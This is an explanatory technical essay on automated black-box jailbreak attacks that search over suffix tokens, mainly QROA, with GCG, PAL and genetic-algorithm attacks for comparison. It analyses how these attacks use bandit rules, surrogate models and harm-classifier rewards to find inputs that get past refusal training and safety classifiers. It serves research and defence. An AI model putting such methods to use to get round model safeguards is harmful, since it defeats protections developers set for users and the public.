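# Black-box jailbreaking by token search: how reward-guided attacks work, how feasible they are, and what they imply for defence

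## What a black-box token-update attack is

A black-box token-update attack is an automated way of finding an input that makes a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. A program appends a short string to the request, sends both to the model, and scores the reply. It then changes part of the string, tries again, and keeps the changes that raise the score. "Black-box" means that the program has no access to the model's internal numbers or calculations. QROA (Query-Response Optimization Attack), which researchers at the consultancy Capgemini Invent first posted in June 2024, is a clear example.

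### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different replies. A reply that the developer has tried to train away usually still has a small probability.

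Developers reduce the chance of harmful replies with a training stage called safety alignment or refusal training. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this stage as guiding a model towards replies that people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful queries. The training shifts the probabilities of the model's replies so that a refusal becomes very likely after a request like those in the training data, but compliance remains possible.

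A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training or safeguards should have prevented. The word comes from phones, where it meant bypassing the manufacturer's restrictions on what an owner could install (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*). The earliest chatbot jailbreaks were handwritten, and users shared them on social media. A jailbreak goes against the content policy of the model's maker, whereas a prompt injection aims to subvert the instructions of a particular application.

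A chatbot user controls only part of what the model reads. The provider puts its own instructions (the system prompt) before the user's message and wraps everything in a fixed template. In a suffix attack, the program leaves the user's request unchanged and alters only the tokens that follow it, at the end of the user's message. Other positions are possible, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats the placement of those tokens, at the front or at the end, as a variable.

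### What each level of access lets an attacker measure

A harmless example shows why the attacker's level of access to the model matters. Suppose the request is "Name a colour", the model nearly always answers "blue", and the attacker wants it to answer "teal".

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, the probability of "teal" would change if the input changed slightly. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible replacement token at every position in the suffix. These estimates are rough because swapping a token is not a small change, but they help the attacker choose which replacements to test.

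With log-probability access (often called grey-box), the attacker loses the directions but still has a graded score. If a change to the suffix raises the probability of "teal" from 0.1% to 0.4%, the attacker sees the rise, even though the model would still answer "blue" almost every time.

With query-response access, the attacker sees "blue" both before and after the change. The change raises the average number of "teal" replies from one to four in a thousand, but detecting that improvement takes thousands of calls. An attacker may get even less information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an attack that gets a single bit per query, which is whether a classifier screening the conversation has flagged it. According to the paper, the core difficulty is telling whether a proposed change improves the attack at all, which is a harder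 version of the "teal" problem.

The literature does not use these labels consistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts sampling probabilities as grey-box information, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level and calls black-box access the weakest form. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks that read output probabilities as white-box. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) calls its attack black-box although it depends on log-probabilities. The strict sense of black-box, in which the attacker sees only the text of the reply, is the useful one for judging feasibility because any chatbot user has that access.

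The provider largely decides whether an attacker has more. When Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed commercial interfaces in early 2024, OpenAI's chat interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each step, Cohere's returned them for the whole vocabulary, and Anthropic's returned none. An attack that ran on one company's model could therefore be impossible to run on another's, regardless of how well that model had been trained to refuse.

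### From gradients to replies alone

The modern line of suffix search began in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG maximises the probability that the reply opens with a sentence agreeing to the request, on the reasoning that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on. That opening is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for harmfulness, which GCG does not maximise directly. Zou and colleagues noticed that if the target were only one agreeable first word, a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, so they made the target sentence repeat the request as well.

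In each round, GCG computes gradients for all positions in the suffix and uses them to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position. It then picks a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to measure the actual probability of the target sentence, and adopts the best. GCG made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method in the comparison. The two algorithms are similar, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this difference mattered.

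GCG needs the model's weights, so it cannot run against a model available only through an API. The PAL attack of Sitawarin and colleagues, from February 2024, got around this by computing gradients on an open model and using them to shortlist candidate suffixes. It sent only the shortlist to the commercial target and ranked those suffixes using the target's log-probabilities. OpenAI reported log-probabilities for only five tokens, and the token PAL needed was often not among them. PAL recovered its probability through an option that let users raise a chosen token's score. OpenAI later changed that option so that it no longer affected the reported log-probabilities, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this made such attacks ineffective.

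Their own method, from April 2024, uses no gradients. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of a first word that signals agreement. This was enough to jailbreak several models that provided log-probabilities or had open weights. Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them, so the researchers could not run the search on those models and used other methods, such as reusing a prompt developed on a different model.

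QROA removes the need for log-probabilities. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) score the full text of each reply with a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, and a small surrogate model learns from those scores which suffixes to try next. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) had published a black-box jailbreak that optimises a suffix nine months earlier, in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, so Jawad and colleagues are wrong to present QROA as the first. The earlier attack uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better candidates in a population, and scores suffixes by how closely the reply resembles a target text. Jawad and colleagues write that this method still needs logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) or other internal data, but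 Lapid and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only textual output.

QROA's contribution is narrower than the paper claims, but still substantial. It added the learned surrogate and a reward that scores the reply for harm instead of comparing it with a fixed text, and its tests included commercial models. The experiments in *Open Sesame!* covered two open models, and Sitawarin and colleagues complained that its effectiveness was unclear without a released implementation.

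The models attacked in these papers include Vicuna, Llama 2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 and early members of the GPT-4 family, and their developers have since replaced them with newer generations. The success rates were measured on systems from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot be assumed to apply to current ones.

The research has continued. In *GAS-Leak-LLM*, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) again evolve suffixes using only the model's replies. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) refines GCG on a white-box source model and keeps essentially the 2023 objective, which is the log-likelihood of an affirmative opening, averaged over a set of training requests. Davies and colleagues attacked newer defences, including the input classifier that screens prompts to GPT-5, and report success without starting from human-written attacks.

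### Attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt

Token search is easy to confuse with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), two 2023 attacks that also need only the target's replies. In both, a second language model reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt, and repeats this until a prompt works. TAP explores several lines of revision as a branching tree. Both reword the prompt in ways that make sense to a reader, whereas token search swaps individual tokens with no regard for meaning and often ends in gibberish.

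Sitawarin and colleagues consider the rewriting approach inherently limited because it can find only prompts that the attacking model is likely to write, while a real attacker can use any token. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that its advantage is needing fewer queries. Both effects come from the language model's prior knowledge of how requests can be phrased, which reduces wasted attempts but also steers the search away from strange strings that might work.

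Some methods are borderline cases. Anifer and colleagues use a language model to turn random words into sentences for the starting population. After that, the genetic algorithm splices suffixes and replaces words at random, guided only by scores. It still counts as a token search here because no model reads the refusal and decides what to write next.

Researchers test both families on shared sets of requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for the GCG paper, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a standardised framework for comparing automated attacks and measuring how robustly models refuse. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, combines a set of forbidden questions with an automatic grader that scores both whether the model refused and how useful its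 reply would be to the person asking.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Jawad and colleagues state the attacker's task as finding the suffix $x$ that maximises

$$S(x, I) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim G(I + x)}\,[\,f(I, t)\,].$$

Here $I$ is the request, and $I + x$ is the request with the suffix appended. $G$ is the target model, and $t$ is a reply sampled from it. The reward function $f$ takes the request and the reply and returns a number, which is higher when the reply does more of what the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, the average reward over all the replies the model might give, each weighted by its probability.

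The score is an average because of the random draw described earlier. Let $f$ be 1 if the model answers "teal" and 0 otherwise. A suffix that produces "teal" in 30% of replies has a score of 0.3, but any single call returns 1 or 0. Judged from a single call, a poor suffix with a score of 0.05 will look perfect one time in twenty. If the provider turns the randomness off, the model gives the same reply every time, so the average equals the value of $f$ for that reply.

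The "teal" reward also shows how the older objectives relate to $S$. When $f$ only checks for a fixed target, $S$ is exactly the probability that the model produces that target. An attacker can calculate this probability directly from log-probabilities, or estimate it by repeated sampling if only the replies are visible. GCG maximises the logarithm of the same quantity, with a sentence agreeing to the request as the target. With a more general $f$, the attacker can no longer read $S$ directly from log-probabilities, but $f$ can judge the whole reply, including one that complies in words nobody specified in advance.

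A universal suffix works on many different requests, so its score is averaged a second time, over a set of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues define the goal differently, as finding any prompt for which a judge returns "yes". That is a fair definition of success, but it gives a search little guidance because every failed attempt gets the same score.

There are too many candidate suffixes to try them all. With 10 positions and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ possible suffixes, and with GPT-2's actual vocabulary there are about $10^{47}$. At a billion attempts per second, trying the smaller number would take about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years. With the smaller vocabulary, a ten-token suffix has 99,990 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token. Even calling the target once for each neighbour would take about four times the 25,000 calls that Jawad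 and colleagues set as their standard budget. An attacker without gradients therefore samples a tiny part of the neighbourhood, with noisy scores, and the attack is feasible only if good suffixes are reasonably common or if the score of one suffix helps predict the scores of similar ones.

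## Theory: why search can work without gradients

An attacker who sees only a model's replies has no gradient to show which changes to a suffix are worth testing, and has to work that out from past results. QROA does this by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. In the basic version, described in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a limited number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a random reward whose distribution depends only on that arm. It does not find out what reward the other arms would have given.

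In *QROA* (Jawad and Brunel, 2024), each suffix is an arm, each call to the target model is a pull, and the harm classifier's score for the reply is the payout. An arm's average payout is the score $S$ that the attacker wants to maximise. *QROA* assumes that the target's behaviour does not depend on earlier prompts, which is reasonable if every call opens a new conversation and the provider does not react to the attacker's previous attempts.

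The third version of the QROA paper, which adds Chenik as an author, keeps the same loop as the second version but creates new suffixes differently, and that difference matters for the theory.

### How one round works

Each round begins with a parent suffix that has scored well. The program makes many variants of it by replacing tokens, on the assumption that a variant of a good suffix is more likely to be good than a random string. Sending every variant to the target would quickly exhaust the query budget, so a surrogate model ranks them first. The surrogate is a small neural network that runs on the attacker's own computer and predicts a suffix's score from its tokens, which takes very little compute. Only the few variants with the highest predicted scores go to the target.

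The program sends the parent to the target again along with the new candidates, because repeated calls tend to bring the parent's average score closer to its true value. The classifier scores each reply, the program updates the running averages, and the surrogate trains on a random sample of stored results before the next round.

When a suffix's average passes a chosen threshold, the program keeps it as a candidate and later tests it with a new batch of calls. The new calls correct for selection bias, because the highest of thousands of noisy averages is usually high partly by chance.

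### Choosing the parent suffix

A program that always chose the suffix with the highest average could stay with an early lucky find and neglect a better suffix that had one bad reply. A program that spread its calls evenly would waste most of them. Bandit researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration, and QROA handles it with an upper-confidence rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule of this type, UCB1, which adds a bonus to each arm's average. The bonus is large for arms with few pulls and shrinks as evidence accumulates. In QROA, the index of a suffix $x$ is

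$$\hat{S}(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n(x)+1}}.$$

Here $\hat{S}(x)$ is the average score of $x$ so far, $n(x)$ is the number of calls used on it, $N$ is the total across all suffixes, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. The suffix with the highest index becomes the parent.

Take a toy program that shows a green or a red light whenever someone types a string. Each string has its own hidden probability of green, and the aim is to find one that gives green often. After 20 tries in total, with $c = 0.5$, the indices might look like this:

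| String | Tries | Share of green | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Any untried string | 0 | none yet, counted as 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

String A has the better record, but the program tries B next because B has the higher index. B has been tried only twice, so its true rate could easily be above A's. If the light is red, B's average falls to 0.33 and its index to 0.77, which puts it behind A. If the light is green, B's index rises to 1.10 and the program tries it again.

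A smaller constant $c$ makes the rule less cautious, so the search commits sooner to whatever looks good. UCB1 uses $c = \sqrt{2}$, and its denominator is $n(x)$ without the added 1. By a standard inequality for averages of scores between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its index is at most about $N^{-2c^2}$. After 20 tries, this bound is 1 in 160,000 with $c = \sqrt{2}$. With $c = 0.5$, as in the toy example, it is 22%, so the index there is an optimistic guess rather than a near-certain upper limit.

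The rule makes sense only if the program chooses among suffixes it has already tried. In the last row of the table, an untried string has an index of 0.87, slightly above A's. QROA has about $10^{40}$ untried suffixes, all with the same bonus, and that bonus grows with $N$. If the program took the maximum over every possible suffix, it would soon spend nearly all its calls on untried strings and rarely return to a good one. The pseudocode in both versions doesn't specify the range of the maximum, but its comment describes the step as selecting the best suffix "so far".

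In QROA, the upper-confidence rule therefore controls which known suffix to vary, while the surrogate controls which new suffixes to test. Unlike the upper-confidence rule, the surrogate's ranking has no bonus for uncertainty, so QROA chooses greedily among new suffixes, which are nearly all of them. If a few unlucky replies lead the surrogate to give low predictions to suffixes containing a useful token, the program may stop testing such suffixes and never collect the evidence that would correct the error.

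### Regression under the name of Q-learning

Jawad and Brunel describe the method as a deep Q-learning framework with experience replay. Q-learning handles actions with delayed consequences by estimating the value of each action in each state, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards available from the next state. A chess program needs something like this because a move that captures nothing may still lead to a win.

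QROA has no states, as Jawad and Brunel acknowledge. The request is fixed, the target model does not change, and one suffix leads to one reply and one score. The surrogate $m$ learns by minimising

$$\sum_x \big(\hat{S}(x) - m(x)\big)^2,$$

the squared difference between each stored suffix's average score and the surrogate's prediction. That is ordinary regression on average rewards. The one element that remains from deep Q-learning is the replay memory, a store of past results from which the program draws random batches, so that the surrogate does not fit only the latest round.

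The label affects which theory can explain the attack's success, though not how well the attack works. Results about Q-learning concern sequences of states, so they don't help explain this attack. The explanation has to come from bandit theory and from how well the regression generalises to untested suffixes.

### What the standard guarantee covers

Bandit researchers usually measure an algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward it loses by not pulling the best arm every time. Auer and colleagues proved that after $n$ pulls of $K$ arms, the expected regret of UCB1 is at most

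$$8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm $i$. The logarithm is what makes the result attractive, because losses grow very slowly once the algorithm has sampled every arm enough.

Both sums run over the arms, however, and UCB1 starts by pulling each arm once, so with $10^{40}$ suffixes it would never finish its first pass. The guarantee also becomes useless with far fewer arms. For an arm that is 0.2 worse than the best, the proof allows about 2,000 wasted pulls in a run of 25,000, so the allowance for a dozen such arms would cover almost the whole run.

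An attacker also has a different aim from the gambler's. Regret counts every bad pull as a loss, but an attacker can tolerate thousands of refusals if the search ends with one good suffix. The bandit literature calls the attacker's aim best-arm identification, and de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021) note in *Bandits with many optimal arms* that an algorithm optimal for regret cannot also be optimal for best-arm identification. The upper-confidence rule is still a sensible heuristic for dividing calls among known suffixes, but the theorem behind it does not explain how QROA could find a good suffix among $10^{40}$.

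### If good suffixes are common

A search can succeed even when there are too many options to try them all. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, study learners that cannot try every option, or "arm", even once, so they sample only a small selection. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) gives the example of searching a very large number of biological features for a biomarker, the one that predicts best on average. Trying more arms makes the searcher more likely to come across a good one, but leaves fewer samples for checking the arms already found.

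In this setting, the share of good arms matters far more than the total number of arms. De Heide and colleagues call this share $p^*$ and note that about $1/p^*$ random draws give a reasonable chance of finding a good arm. If one suffix in 100 worked, random sampling would find one quickly, whether there were a thousand suffixes or $10^{40}$. In de Heide and colleagues' bounds, $1/p^*$ replaces the number of arms. They also show that an algorithm can identify a good arm without knowing $p^*$ in advance, as an attacker would have to.

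Search does much worse if nearly perfect suffixes are rare. A common assumption in this literature is that the share of arms within $\epsilon$ of the best average is about $\epsilon^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, one arm in 100 comes within 0.1 of the best, and with $\alpha = 10$, one in ten billion does. By the rates de Heide and colleagues report, the best arm found after $T$ samples then falls short of the optimum by roughly $T^{-1/\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is at least 2. After 25,000 samples, that shortfall is about 0.006 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.36 for $\alpha = 10$, ignoring constants. But a suffix that works only one time in five still counts as a success under the ASR@20% measure, and such suffixes may be much more common.

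Blind sampling alone could therefore account for some successful jailbreaks. To find out how many, researchers would have to run QROA at the same budget, choosing variants at random instead of by the surrogate's ranking. Neither version of the paper reports such a test, so its success rates do not show how much the learned ranking contributes.

### If similar suffixes earn similar scores

The other way to search a huge space is to learn about many suffixes from one call. *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (2014) studies problems in which the average reward of one arm may depend on the rewards of others. In many such problems, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs, while the regret of an ordinary upper-confidence rule keeps growing. Auer and colleagues' guarantee for UCB1 still holds when rewards are related, but UCB1 does not use those relations,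 so QROA relies on a surrogate model to do so.

If each token at each position in the toy program added a fixed amount to the chance of green, whatever the other tokens were, then with ten positions and 10,000 tokens there would be only 100,000 amounts to learn instead of $10^{40}$ unrelated scores. Each try would also give information about every other string with the same token in the same position. Choosing the best token for each position in turn would be certain to produce the best string.

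This approach fails with other reward patterns. If green required two particular tokens together and neither helped alone, changing one token at a time would show no progress. A ten-token string has about 4.5 billion variants in which exactly two tokens differ, far too many to test. In the extreme case, only one string gives green. No method can then do better than trying strings one by one, which means testing half of them on average.

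Bandit theorists usually express similarity through a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast rewards can change:

$$|S(x) - S(y)| \le D(x,y).$$

$D(x,y)$ is the distance between arms $x$ and $y$, so arms that are close together must have similar average rewards. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013) study this problem for any kind of distance in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*. For each space, they derive a limit on performance and an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to it.

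The condition helps because it lets an algorithm rule out whole regions. The zooming algorithm in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* keeps a margin of error around each tested arm's average. It does not test a neighbouring arm until that margin is smaller than the distance between the two, because the results so far could not distinguish them. As an arm is tested more, its margin shrinks and the arms around it become worth testing. An upper-confidence rule directs most tests to promising regions, so the search becomes finer there than elsewhere. QROA does something loosely similar when it repeatedly tests a good parent and focuses on that parent's variants.

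However, the zooming algorithm must be given the distance in advance, and *Lipschitz Bandits* (2014) likewise assumes that the decision maker knows the structure. QROA has no known distance. Its surrogate represents each token by a list of numbers taken from GPT-2, where tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. Jawad and Brunel write that this "ensures" that learning about one suffix improves the predictions for suffixes close to it.

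That claim is too strong. The representation makes it easy for the surrogate to give similar predictions for similar suffixes, but it cannot make the target respond to them similarly. Two words with nearly the same meaning may have quite different effects on whether a model refuses. The paper does not report how well the surrogate predicts scores for suffixes it has not trained on, or how quickly scores diverge as suffixes become less alike. Either measurement could help check the claim.

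Even a correct Lipschitz condition may not help much if suffixes can differ in many independent ways. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the worst-case regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space of arms. Again ignoring constants, the average loss per round after 25,000 rounds is about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.43 in ten. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so a ten-token suffix could be treated as having 7,680 dimensions, which gives a loss of 0.999. An algorithm that did no better than this would have learned almost nothing. Adaptive methods such as zooming do better when the good arms occupy only a small, simple part of the space, so an attacker has to hope that the good suffixes do.

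*Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2009) gives an exact condition under which Lipschitz problems become "completely intractable", meaning that no algorithm's average loss per round shrinks to zero. One example is an infinite collection of arms that are all equally far apart. Suffixes of a fixed length form a finite set, so the condition never applies to them, and their regret can grow only logarithmically in the long run. But that rate may appear only after far more rounds than any attack uses, so the result is little evidence that a budget of 25,000 calls is enough.

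Smoothness also means that one good suffix is surrounded by many other fairly good ones. If a suffix scores 0.8 and changing any single token alters a score by at most 0.1, then all 99,990 of its one-token neighbours score at least 0.7, and the roughly $10^{14}$ suffixes three tokens away score at least 0.5. A search that starts from any of these suffixes has a good chance of finding higher-scoring ones.

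The search first has to reach the hill. A random suffix has to match the peak in at least three positions before the condition guarantees it a score of 0.1, and that happens about once in eight billion draws. The search can therefore work only if there are a great many such hills, or if they are much wider than this example assumes, perhaps because tokens with similar meanings are interchangeable. So the attack depends both on similar suffixes earning similar scores and on the search finding some measurable score early on.

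The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues provides indirect evidence for local structure. It makes progress through small edits, which would hardly work if such edits completely scrambled the model's response. But the search uses log-probabilities, so its success does not establish that QROA's reward, which comes from sampled replies, gives enough guidance.

### Changing one token or half of them

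In the second version of the paper, the search is local. It picks one position in the parent suffix at random, considers every possible replacement there, and uses the surrogate to rank the results. Jawad and Brunel explain that changing one token at a time keeps the search from moving too far from a promising suffix.

The third version gives every position a 50% chance of changing, so in a ten-token suffix, five tokens change on average. Only about 1% of variants differ in exactly one position, and about 95% differ in three or more. This step can produce any suffix, so the variants aren't confined to a limited region, though Jawad and colleagues still call the result a "local neighborhood".

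The new step is closer to crossover in a genetic algorithm, where a child takes some parts from one parent and the rest from another, except that here the second parent is a random string. A variant keeps each original token with probability one half. If a suffix works because of two tokens, a quarter of its variants keep both, but if it works because of six, only one in 64 keeps them all. Large changes therefore make it harder to refine a good suffix, though they can find combinations that single replacements would miss.

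The surrogate can compensate, because the attacker can create and rank thousands of variants without calling the target. If the surrogate has learned which tokens matter, it can discard variants that have lost them. The third version therefore depends more heavily on the surrogate than the second does. With a useless surrogate, the second version would still test close relatives of a good suffix, while the third would test suffixes that are about half random.

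QROA's reported success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 74.1% in the second version to 84% in the third, measured as ASR@20% with a budget of 25,000 calls. The third version changes more tokens at each step, which evidently did not stop the attack from working. The rise cannot be attributed to this change, however, because no experiment varied only the number of changed tokens; the two figures come from separate sets of main results. There are several possible explanations for the attack's continued success. Scores may be similar even among suffixes that share only half their tokens, the surrogate may accurately predict which tokens are useful wherever they occur, or effective suffixes for Vicuna may be so common that a partly random search finds them. The argument that QROA succeeds by moving in small steps through a smooth landscape applies only to the second version.

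### When every reply scores zero

All of this depends on the search receiving some reward. Suppose that only one variant in 10,000 ever earns any, and that it does so on every call. A program trying variants at random will then need about 10,000 calls, on average, to get its first reward. The chance of finding such a variant within 10,000 calls is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 calls to reach 95%. If the variant earns a reward on only one call in five, the average rises to 50,000 calls.

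While every reward is zero, the surrogate and the upper-confidence rule don't help, and the search amounts to random sampling. A surrogate trained only on zeros learns to predict zero for everything, so its ranking is arbitrary. The upper-confidence rule favours suffixes with fewer tries because all the averages are equal.

The underlying landscape may not be flat. As in the "teal" example, a change to the suffix can make a rewarded reply several times more likely without producing one within the query budget. A reward that gives partial credit can help if replies short of full compliance differ in ways the reward can detect.

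Jawad and Brunel ran into this problem with Llama 2. When they started from random suffixes, the model kept returning the same refusal and the score was often zero. They describe the response landscape in the tested region as almost flat, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a hard exploration problem. One of Jawad and Brunel's remedies was to double the suffix from 10 tokens to 20, which raises the number of candidates from $10^{40}$ to $10^{80}$. By de Heide and colleagues' reasoning, this need not make the search harder, and it helps if a larger share of the longer suffixes work. Jawad and Brunel also replaced the surrogate's GPT-2 token representations with Vicuna's, to match Llama 2's architecture more closely.

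Their other remedy was to start with ten successful suffixes that GCG had produced for other requests. They stored these in the replay memory and had QROA adapt them to new requests. This gives the surrogate something to learn from and moves the search to a region where rewards are more common. QROA's own loop used only replies, but GCG finds its suffixes with gradients, so someone needed a model's weights before the search on Llama 2 began. The results on that model therefore show how well QROA can adapt a suffix that already works, but leave open whether it could have found one from a random start.

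## Controlled experiments on the reward

A different reward might have helped QROA on Llama 2, where the reward it used was often zero. Published success rates don't show which reward is best, because the attacks also differ in search method, budget, target and judge. A few experiments change little besides the reward, so their results are easier to interpret.

### What each reward measures

In this hypothetical example, a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about baking, and an attacker wants a bread recipe. The table gives rough, invented scores under four kinds of reward.

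| Reply that a prompt tends to produce | Likelihood of an agreeing opening | Similarity to an agreeing sentence | Yes-or-no classifier | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and mentions baking bread | Low | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees to explain how to bake bread, then refuses | High | High | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the ingredients but gives no method | Low | Low | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gives the full recipe with no introduction | Low | Low | 1 | 1 |

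GCG's reward is the likelihood the model assigns to an agreeing opening, so computing it requires log-probabilities. Each score takes little compute because the model does not have to write a reply, and it is exact because nothing is sampled. The reward covers only the opening, so a prompt that elicits agreement and nothing useful can score higher than one that elicits full instructions.

A similarity reward compares the reply with a sentence written in advance, so it needs only the reply's text. Lapid and colleagues used one in their genetic algorithm. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad, 2024) used another, BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. The researchers took suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna-7B and trained a small model to generate variants for Mistral-7B,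 which they treated as a black box. On 400 requests held back from the search, the success rate rose from 87% with GCG's suffix to 91%. The researchers acknowledge that the test was lenient, because any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, even one that changed the subject. They tested no other reward, so the result shows only that text similarity can slightly improve suffixes that already work well.

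An entailment model estimates whether one statement follows from another, so it depends less on shared wording. It can still reward a response that promises help but gives none, if the statement it checks is that the target model agrees to help.

QROA's harm classifier is a small language model that needs only the text of the request and the reply, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jawad and colleagues cite an accuracy of 92% for it, but a search is more likely to find its errors than a fixed set of examples is, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. If the classifier gave a high score to 1% of refusals, 25,000 refusals would produce 250 false rewards. Retesting a suffix filters out high scores caused by chance variation in the replies, but not classifier errors like these if the same classifier scores the new replies. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels may also score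 partial answers close to 0 or 1 instead of somewhere in between.

A graded score measures how far the whole reply does what the attacker wants, and again needs only text. A large language model can score replies against a marking scheme, but this is slow and expensive when a search makes thousands of calls. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small model called HarmSig, which imitates the harm ratings of three larger models and so inherits their mistakes. HarmSig also scores the reply without seeing the request, so it could give a high score to a harmful answer to the wrong question. The ECHO attack reduces this risk by rejecting edited prompts that lose the request's key words.

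### Agreement without compliance

An agreeing opening became the usual proxy because, in many safety-trained models, the first few tokens largely determine the rest of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares Llama and Gemma models with their unaligned versions and finds that token probabilities differ most in the first few tokens. It attributes this to training. People who write example refusals do not start them with harmful text, so the model sees few examples of recovering from a harmful opening. Later training scores the model's own replies, nearly all of which open with a refusal, so it rarely penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model less because they are consistent with the refusal already under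 way.

An agreeing opening therefore gets past the part of the reply that safety training changed most, but the model can still refuse afterwards. Let $A$ be the event that the reply opens with the target phrase, and $H$ the event that the whole reply is harmful. Then

$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(H \mid \text{not } A).$$

The proxy measures only $P(A)$. Suppose one suffix produces the opening in 60% of replies, and the model follows through in 10% of those. Another suffix produces the opening in 30% of replies, and the model follows through in 70% of those. If we ignore harmful replies that open differently, the first suffix works 6% of the time and the second 21%, but the proxy scores the first higher.

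*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a GCG suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of opening its reply with the target sentence, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. A search that maximised the probability of the target sentence could therefore still fail as an attack.

The choice of phrase also matters, because the usual stock openings are unlike what many modern models write and so are hard to produce by changing the prompt, as *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out. *AdvPrefix* (2024) keeps GCG's search but replaces the standard opening with one chosen for the target model. Success on Llama-3-8B rose from 27.8% to 82.2% as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and three other judges also showed large rises.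 On Llama-3.1-8B, success rose only from 48.0% to 56.8%. Poor results with one fixed opening therefore do not show that every reward of this kind performs badly.

### Changing the reward in a fixed search

Jawad and colleagues ran QROA on Vicuna-7B with two rewards and a budget of 25,000 queries. ASR@20% was 84% when the harm classifier supplied the reward and 67% when an entailment model did.

The gap may be 11 points instead of 17, because the paper's main results for Vicuna-7B show 78% at 25,000 queries and reach 84% only at 30,000. Using 78% would also reduce the improvement over QROA's second version to about four points. The paper does not state how many requests the comparison used. It cannot have been the 50 used in the main experiments, because every percentage would then be a multiple of two, and 67% is not. If the number was close to 50, a gap of 17 points is about twice its standard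 error, but a gap of 11 points could easily be chance.

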